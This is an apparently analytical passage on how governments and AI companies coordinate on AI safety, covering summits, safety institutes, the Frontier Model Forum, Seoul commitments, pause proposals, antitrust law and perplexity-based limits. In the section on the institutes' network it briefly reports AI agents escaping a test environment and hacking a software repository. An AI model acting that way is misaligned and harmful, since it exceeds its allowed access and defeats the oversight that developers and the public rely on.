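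Economists have long worried that firms will use this power to protect themselves from competition. The New York Stock Exchange made its members charge fixed commissions until 1975, so its self-regulation enforced a cartel. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many leading shares on the NASD's Nasdaq market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers. Rules can also burden small firms more than large ones, even unintentionally, because small firms spread the cost of compliance over fewer customers.

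Defenders reply that public supervision can control these abuses. The SEC can reject a rule that restricts competition without good reason, and people from outside the industry now outnumber its representatives on FINRA's board. Competition law discourages members of an unsupervised trade association from jointly punishing a rival, which is partly why Responsible Care had such weak penalties. An industry that wants to discipline its own members may therefore need a government to authorise and supervise it.

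Critics also argue that self-regulation delays proper regulation. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Irresponsible Care* claims that the chemical industry started its programme to deflect criticism of its safety record. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study by Michael Givel, who used the association's confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

Such a motive does not show that the effort succeeded. Congress passed new rules on chemical accidents in 1990, a year after Responsible Care began. It did not overhaul the main American law on toxic chemicals, passed in 1976, until 2016, but the programme may not explain that delay, because the industry would have lobbied against stricter laws without it. A firm that has already paid to meet a voluntary standard may even want the government to impose it on competitors.

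The objection is weaker when a self-regulatory body works alongside a regulator. The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill held up INPO as a model for the oil industry. According to Oil & Gas Journal, the commission wanted self-policing "as an important supplement to government oversight". It also warned against giving the job to the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, but in 2011 the oil companies set up their new safety centre inside the institute.

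## Governments' forums and networks on AI safety

Governments have founded several coordination bodies for artificial intelligence since 2020. Most of them produce declarations that each government can sign or ignore. The United States and China, which lead the field, have each stayed out of several of these bodies. None of the bodies has a penalty as strong as that of FINRA, which can expel a brokerage firm for withholding documents.

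### A partnership inside the OECD

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the scientific panel that advises governments on climate change. American officials resisted at first because they feared it would lead to heavy regulation. By May 2020 they had come to see it as a way for democracies to counter China's use of the technology, and they agreed to join. The following month fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

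The mandate of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) was to help governments put principles for responsible AI into practice. Its experts wrote reports and ran small pilot projects on subjects such as data and the future of work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) housed its secretariat, and Canada and France paid for centres in Montreal and Paris that supported the experts. GPAI could not require companies or governments to do anything, and China never joined.

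By 2024 GPAI had 29 members, but much of its work overlapped with that of the OECD, which had its own AI principles and expert groups. That July the two combined their work under GPAI's name, in a partnership of 44 countries. Members did not simply abandon GPAI, since the merger made it more secure. But GPAI's working groups dated from before ChatGPT, and governments worried about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, had already created a new forum for it.

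### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that 28 countries and the EU backed the summit's declaration, a text of about 1,300 words on the risks of advanced AI and possible ways to address them. Both the United States and China signed.

The summits have no permanent secretariat, common budget or voting rule. The host chooses the main subject and leads the drafting, and each government then decides whether to sign. A single government cannot stop the others from signing, although it could under a consensus rule. Governments that sign take on no legal duties.

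| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes |

At the Seoul summit, ministers agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's list of signatories does not include China. AI companies made their own safety commitments at the summit.

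The Paris summit had a broader agenda and more than 1,000 participants. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, its size made consensus harder to reach but helped France attract investment. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counts 58 countries, while CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the agreement at the Paris AI summit, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, said that international rules should foster AI technology rather than strangle it, as VOV World (2025) reported. A British spokesman said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. If both governments meant what they said, a more demanding text might have persuaded Britain to sign but would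 have made the United States even less likely to do so. Some observers suspected that Britain was mainly aligning itself with Washington.

In New Delhi a year later, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed a declaration whose commitments were voluntary. American policy had not softened, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. The United States seems to have signed the declaration because it required so little. Barrett describes the same exchange of weak obligations for full participation in treaties that everyone joins.

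Counting signatures is a poor way to judge the summits. Their more durable results came from work by smaller groups between meetings, including a network of government testing institutes and a regular scientific report on AI safety led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate series of meetings on military uses of AI. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in February 2023. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts did not invite Russia.

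The second meeting, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed blueprint. Sixty-one governments endorsed it, including the United States, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI, and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing.

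The number of signatories fell as the texts became more specific, as Downs and his colleagues would predict for deeper agreements. But the American government also changed between the second and third meetings, so the wording may not have been the deciding factor. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their rivals do not.

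China's decision not to endorse the Seoul blueprint in 2024 is harder to explain by the content of the text. Two months later, China's president, Xi Jinping, met the American president, Joe Biden, and agreed to much the same principle of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons that the blueprint had included. China may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to make such a promise directly to the United States rather than in a forum run by American allies.

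### The network of AI safety institutes

After the Bletchley summit, Britain, the United States and several other countries set up institutes to test advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), ten countries and the EU affirmed the importance of coordinating this work. The UK government said at the time that a new network would share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents".

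The institutes launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the American institute as its first chair. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

*The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), contains the network's founding mission statement, which covers research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. The members qualified their plans in all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and set no budget, voting rule or minimum contribution. They also no longer listed incident monitoring among their tasks.

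The members did run joint tests. Before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B. Meta had released the model for anyone to download, so the institutes did not need access to company secrets. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, tested models' safeguards in ten languages and found them somewhat weaker outside English. A third, which the members reported in July 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions.

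Two institutes can get different results from the same model if their testing methods differ. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer system on 20% of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will record a 20% chance of success, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will record 89%. Governments that compared the two figures might think they came from different models.

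### San Diego and after

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said the change reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex emphasised the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

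The two governments that had done most to start the network had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed in San Diego on several principles for testing. Evaluators should state their aims before they begin, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They should also consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

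Members also did not settle how much evaluators should publish, since details of a dangerous ability could help someone reproduce it. Nor did they agree on whether evaluators should use risk models, which explain how the ability they measure could lead to real-world harm. Without one, an institute can still measure how well an AI model answers chemistry questions, but a government would find it hard to tell whether a higher score should worry it.

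The network met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. By then it had completed its first guidance document, for independent organisations that test models. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get a model's best performance and find faults in a test.

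Three members also published papers on questions left open in San Diego. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI system rather than the model alone. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods while withholding sensitive details, such as data on chemical weapons. The French institute advised evaluators with little money or time to start with quick tests and to ask which decision the results would inform. The network planned to turn to guidance on agents next.

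### Two readings of the narrower mandate

With these changes, members arguably abandoned the substance of the network's mandate. In 2024 they had planned to watch for harms, but by the end of 2025 they were mainly discussing measurement. This left the network poorly prepared for the incidents of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the software repository Hugging Face. Governments then called for shared reporting of serious incidents, which was close to what the network had originally planned to do.

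Alternatively, a technical mandate may have kept the United States in the network and its work going. The Trump administration was withdrawing from dozens of international organisations that winter, but UK AISI still listed the United States as a member in 2026. The network's guidance builds on a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American institute. Members finished that guidance after San Diego, so the narrower network was still producing work.

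Members had dropped incident monitoring from their stated tasks by November 2024, when Biden was still president, which suggests that the Trump administration was not responsible for the whole change. The British government did not present the new name as an American demand, and Britain had moved its own institute's focus towards national security. So there is little direct evidence that the United States would have left if the word "safety" had stayed in the name.

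It is also hard to say how much the United States has contributed since. A country can remain on a list of members while sending junior staff or sharing little, as Gray found with dying trade organisations. UK AISI's accounts of the network's work after San Diego describe workshops and documents, but no joint test like the three earlier ones. Members' backing may have declined, or members may have concluded from those tests that they needed to agree on methods first.

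Narrowing a mandate can be sensible when members disagree about the larger aim. Agreeing on test methods is like the river countries' choice of a zero mark, so the network can do it with little money and no penalties. Staff who know one another could also take on more if their governments changed their minds, as the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation did when its members gave it new tasks in 1961.

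However, the remaining work may no longer address the problem that led governments to create the body. Comparable tests help a government to recognise a dangerous model, but they do not stop a company from releasing one. A network that produces respectable work can also make it easier for governments to put off creating anything stronger. Whether this has happened is unclear, because the governments that wanted more in late 2026 did propose a new institution.

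### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on non-military AI. One is an Independent International Scientific Panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without telling governments what to do. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all UN members can discuss policy. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

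The United States let the resolution pass without a vote but later opposed the choice of experts. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel could start work because the Assembly votes by majority. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the appointments.

The panel still depends on outsiders for evidence, since much of what is known about the newest models is held inside companies. A majority of the Assembly can appoint scientists to the panel but cannot make an American company answer their questions. In September 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the panel's first thematic brief. He also invited outside experts to contribute, including staff of frontier laboratories and safety institutes, according to Elbalad News' *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة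 على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and the two countries reached an agreement on nuclear weapons that November. Senior officials from both countries met again on 20 September 2026, shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

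After that summit, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

The dialogue has only two members, so each government has to trust just one other, which makes an assurance problem easier to solve than it would be among ten. The two also have jurisdiction over most of the companies that build frontier models. But either can end the talks at will, and there is no independent staff to check what the other side reports. An incident channel will be useful only if a government is willing to admit to its main rival that it has lost control of something.

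China also supports a larger forum. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The United States is unlikely to want China to host an organisation that might set rules for American companies.

### The September call and the Paris call

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal for stronger international oversight. Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

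The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed agreed capability thresholds.

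The appeal's signatories included Germany, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal did not create an agency, specify the thresholds or set up a testing regime. Governments would still have to negotiate these.

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and companies together, partly by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories left it open to others, so official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves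 out the Japanese company Sakana AI. That makes these nine countries and nine companies:

- Countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Only five of the nine countries had signed the September appeal when Stanciuc (2026) reported on it the next day in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The United States and China had not signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had not signed either.

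The firmest promise in the Paris call is developers' commitment to have mechanisms that can stop their models, including during training and internal use. Developers also promised to disclose known risks, but to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. They also recognised the value of common classifications and timely reports for incidents, and of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

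They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that the competent national authorities had set or recognised. The effect of this promise depends on national law, because a company has nothing to comply with if its country has no such standards. The home government of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did not sign.

The French group CeSIA objected that the call had no means of enforcement, and Libnanews (2026) noted that the French presidency had given no timetable or sanctions. These criticisms are fair, though stronger terms might have put off some signatories. The call's main advantage over the September appeal is that several frontier model developers have accepted it. Their acceptance could get information to evaluators even while the US government stays out.

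### Working without the leading powers

How much a body loses by the absence of the United States and China depends on its task:

| Body | The United States and China | What it can do without their help |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI at the OECD | The United States is a member; China is not | Compare national policies and advise its members |
| AI summits | Both signed in New Delhi | Start joint projects among willing governments |
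| REAIM | Neither signed in A Coruña | Set common rules for the signatories' own armed forces |
| Institutes' network | The United States is a member; China is not | Agree on methods and test models that anyone can download |
| UN scientific panel | The United States voted against appointing its members; China voted in favour | Summarise published research |
| Paris call | Neither had signed when reported | Gather results and incident reports from the companies that signed |

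Access to unreleased models is harder to secure, but possible. UK AISI has tested American models before their release by agreement with the companies. These agreements do not require the US government to join anything, but the companies can end them, and the US government might discourage them.

Verified limits on the most capable models would need both leading powers to take part. If only the September signatories agreed to stop at some level of capability, most of the companies able to reach it would be outside the agreement. Governments faced a similar difficulty in 1935, when an oil embargo on Italy would have depended on American companies that the League could not control. With AI, the companies outside the agreement would be the leading ones, so their rivals inside it would give up business without making anyone much safer.

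### Stronger designs and the objections to them

Supporters of a new international institution argue that existing forums cannot check whether anyone keeps a promise. An institution with its own inspectors could give each government some evidence about the others' laboratories, which would help if governments were willing to keep their promises as long as others did too. But the inspectors would need access to the places where companies train their models. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, and China has not shown that it would open its laboratories to foreign inspectors.

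Governments could write a minimum participation rule that delays any limits until both powers have joined. This would protect each power from being restricted alone, but it would also let either one block the agreement for everyone. Countries that wanted to start sooner would have to wait or settle for a smaller agreement.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a system that would penalise countries for staying out. An international organisation would certify whether a country's rules for civilian AI met a common standard, and members would restrict trade in AI products, and in the specialised chips used to make them, with countries that failed. These restrictions resemble those in the Montreal Protocol. They would be difficult to use against the United States or China, because members would lose access to the best models and many of the chips. The threat to restrict trade might then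 be no more credible than the nine countries' threat in Barrett's model to give up a profitable treaty over one holdout.

Others would rather use national law. Matthias Spielkamp of the German group AlgorithmWatch objected to the September appeal because, he argued, a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his argument that the EU and the American government could act immediately by enforcing existing European rules and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He said that executives facing prison, or companies facing fines in the billions, would soon change their behaviour.

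Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, made a similar criticism of the Paris call. He told Global News that he had nothing against its contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The experience of nuclear operators supports him, since managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant changed course only after the government's regulator closed it.

National enforcement has limits too. The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it has less control over a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during internal tests. Governments also want different things from regulation. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

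The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to give AI a prominent place in Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it normally works by consensus and has no permanent staff to carry out what its members decide.

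## Company consortia and pledges on AI safety

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, seven years before governments met at Bletchley Park. They set up this coordination body to study AI's effects on society and agree on good practice. It grew to about a hundred members, most of them universities, charities and other non-profit groups.

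The Partnership on AI has mostly produced guidance, such as its 2023 recommendations on labelling pictures and videos made with AI. It also started a public database of incidents in which AI systems caused harm. But companies can ignore the Partnership's advice and remain members. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying it had seen no sign that the Partnership had changed how its corporate members behaved.

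### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a narrower body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its goals included safety research, independent evaluations and shared best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives three conditions for membership. A company must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms others on benchmarks, so the standard rises as the technology improves.

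Each of the six member companies has one board seat. Most of the people in those seats work on policy or public affairs, and none has a title that suggests authority over what their company trains or releases.

The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The nuclear operators' institute, which sends inspectors into every American plant, had a budget of roughly $100 million by 2010. The Forum needs less because it mainly brings experts together and publishes reports, but $3 million would not pay for regular tests of its members' models.

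A separate $12 million fund from the four founders and several philanthropic donors supports outside research. One grant helped the group SecureBio write 322 questions about practical problems in virology, which companies can use to check whether their models could help someone work with dangerous viruses.

The Forum has also made some progress on common standards. In May 2025 it described an emerging consensus among its members on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. It has proposed that companies publish some results of biological tests, show others only to trusted experts and keep the rest private.

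### What members share with one another

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information. The Frontier Model Forum lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, such as a way of wording a request that gets round a model's safeguards.
- Threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with a model.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in developing weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

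Companies have good reasons to share information about safeguard bypasses and suspicious accounts. A method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, and a company loses almost nothing by reporting a suspicious account.

Members also share an interest in stopping rivals from copying their models. A rival can put millions of questions to a model and use the answers to train a cheaper one, a practice called distillation. In 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese companies. This work serves both the members' commercial interests and the Forum's mandate.

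Reporting a dangerous ability is less attractive, because it may show competitors how far ahead a company is, and reporting one's own mistakes is even less so. None of the three categories plainly covers a company's own accidents, such as a faulty test environment that lets AI agents reach the internet, although a company could report such an escape as a capability of concern. The annual report gives no count of the items shared, so outsiders cannot tell how much members use the agreement.

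The report also describes no power to inspect a member, delay a release or impose a penalty.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made more specific promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four others joined later. The twenty included every member of the Forum, along with xAI, Nvidia and Chinese firms such as Zhipu.

Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, what threshold would make a risk intolerable, and what the company would do if a model reached it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold.

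The last promise was strong, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model has reached them. The signatories did not appoint anyone to check on the companies. League of Nations members had much the same freedom to judge after 1921.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in 2025, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one. xAI had only a draft in time for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for the final version, and published it in August.

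In December 2025, the research group SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

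SaferAI's criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could score low without breaking its word. But SaferAI also found that companies generally did not specify what level of capability would make them pause development, which is closer to a breach because they had promised in Seoul to explain what they would do at their thresholds.

A company may behave better or worse than the written framework that SaferAI graded. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to measure behaviour by scoring sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct, using promises the companies had made earlier to the White House. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The method penalises secrecy, and companies have some reason to keep quiet about security,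 so the 17% probably understates what they do to protect these files.

The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments concerned Google. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise to be open about its testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The dispute could not be settled because there was no agreed date for publication and nobody to rule on the question.

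### Pacing the frontier

In 2026 some leaders of AI companies began to argue that the companies were moving too fast. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He wrote that no laboratory had solved it well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra model three days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

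Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that he set out three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

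Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings irresponsible, and President Donald Trump dismissed them as hoaxes.

A company can admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else, which is probably why this was the step Anthropic and OpenAI were ready to promise. A company that slows down alone, however, may fall behind its competitors.

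But the first step could make the second easier. Suppose that five companies lead the field, and that slowing down makes sense for each only if the other four do the same. If a company thinks each rival is 80% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, it would put the chance that all four do so at about 41%. In the flood wall example, a member should build only if the chance is above one half, so with the same payoffs the company would carry on at full speed. If it thought each rival was 90% likely to keep its word, the chance would be about 66% and it would slow down.

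Evaluators working inside each company might provide the extra confidence if they are free to tell the other companies what they find. They would help much less if some companies would most like to race ahead while the others stop, because better information does not solve a free-riding problem.

### What competition law allows

American antitrust law may stop companies from agreeing to slow AI development even if they all want to. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised this problem after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

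An earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes how such a pause could work. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops certain work and notifies the others, who stop related work until adequate safeguards are in place. In the loosest version, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. Alternatively, developers could agree in advance to pause, a single auditor could test all their models, or the law could require them to stop. According to the proposal, antitrust law is one of the main obstacles.

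The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever their motives. For other kinds of agreement, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to competition, and safety does not easily count as one of those benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

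Strict antitrust limits on cooperation between competitors have some justification. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented their agreement as cooperation on a public problem, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. An agreement among AI companies to move slowly could similarly protect whoever was ahead when it began.

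Much of what the AI companies have discussed does not seem to need an antitrust waiver. Each can give evaluators access or delay its own model, as long as it decides alone. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to violate antitrust law, which should cover much of what the Forum's members share. Companies may also lobby Congress together.

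A binding agreement not to train models beyond a certain capability is much riskier, because it restricts what customers will be able to buy. The government could reduce the risk in several ways:

| Government action | What it would do for the companies |
|---|---|
| A business review letter from the Justice Department | Indicate that the department does not intend to sue, although states and private parties still could |
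| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Give them a defence in court, if officials sponsor the agreement and make the required findings about national defence |
| An exemption passed by Congress | Protect whatever conduct the exemption covers |
| A law that sets the limit itself | Remove the need for an agreement |

A letter from the government saying that it does not plan to bring an antitrust case might be enough for a short pause between companies that trust the government not to change its mind. For lasting limits, they would probably want a statute, because customers and competitors could still sue for three times their losses. An American exemption would leave European competition law in force. A limit set by law would also bind companies that would never have signed an agreement.

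### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to cross common limits on capability until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone". Competition law makes this sort of agreement difficult. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027 and outpace improvements in monitoring.

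The limits would be based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, the small unit of text it reads and writes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

To calculate perplexity, testers take the probability the model gave to each token that came next, find the geometric mean of those probabilities and divide 1 by the result. Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. This means the average uncertainty in the model's predictions was the same as if four tokens had been equally likely each time.

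A company can measure a model's perplexity during training, before it has built a product or tested for particular dangers. A limit on perplexity could therefore take effect early, and it would not depend on anyone knowing which dangerous abilities to test for.

But companies would need to agree on how to measure it. Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes their perplexity. If one model splits a passage into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, another that predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 250 tokens will have a perplexity of about 5.3. Measuring predictions per character of text would remove this difference. The companies would also need test passages that none of the models had seen during training.

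Perplexity also doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable. After learning to predict text, models usually go through further training on tasks such as programming, and developers then give them tools. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more powerful in these later stages. Pachocki would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements", which could account for these gains, but he did not specify the other measurements.

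Altman endorsed the proposal and linked it to companies' earlier promises to the White House to develop standards, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. California had sued OpenAI the week before, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards, as Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports. The same article quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, as finding it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of AI systems that improved themselves without constraint. He called for urgent progress on safety, but the article does not report him accepting a common limit.

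On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks. He considered this substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is nearly half the lead. Even so, a single company can manage a delay of this length more easily than an open-ended limit.

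Amodei also asked Congress to give the government the power to halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily, and to require risk assessments and outside evaluators to work inside companies. He also proposed making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay arguing for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

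### A standards authority without a government

Some companies have also tried to create a permanent body with more power than the Forum. The idea came from Hassabis, who proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, which polices stockbrokers. The new body would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if needed, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need first-rate staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

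OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI safety body. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

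李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, describes the tasks that the planners had in mind:

- Supporting tests by outsiders before companies release their models.
- Setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Spelling out how companies should carry out voluntary promises they have already made.
- Certifying independent auditors.

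These tasks correspond to several weaknesses in the earlier arrangements. A rule on incident reports would cover accidents that the Forum's agreement does not clearly include. A shared interpretation of the voluntary promises might have settled the dispute over Google's model.

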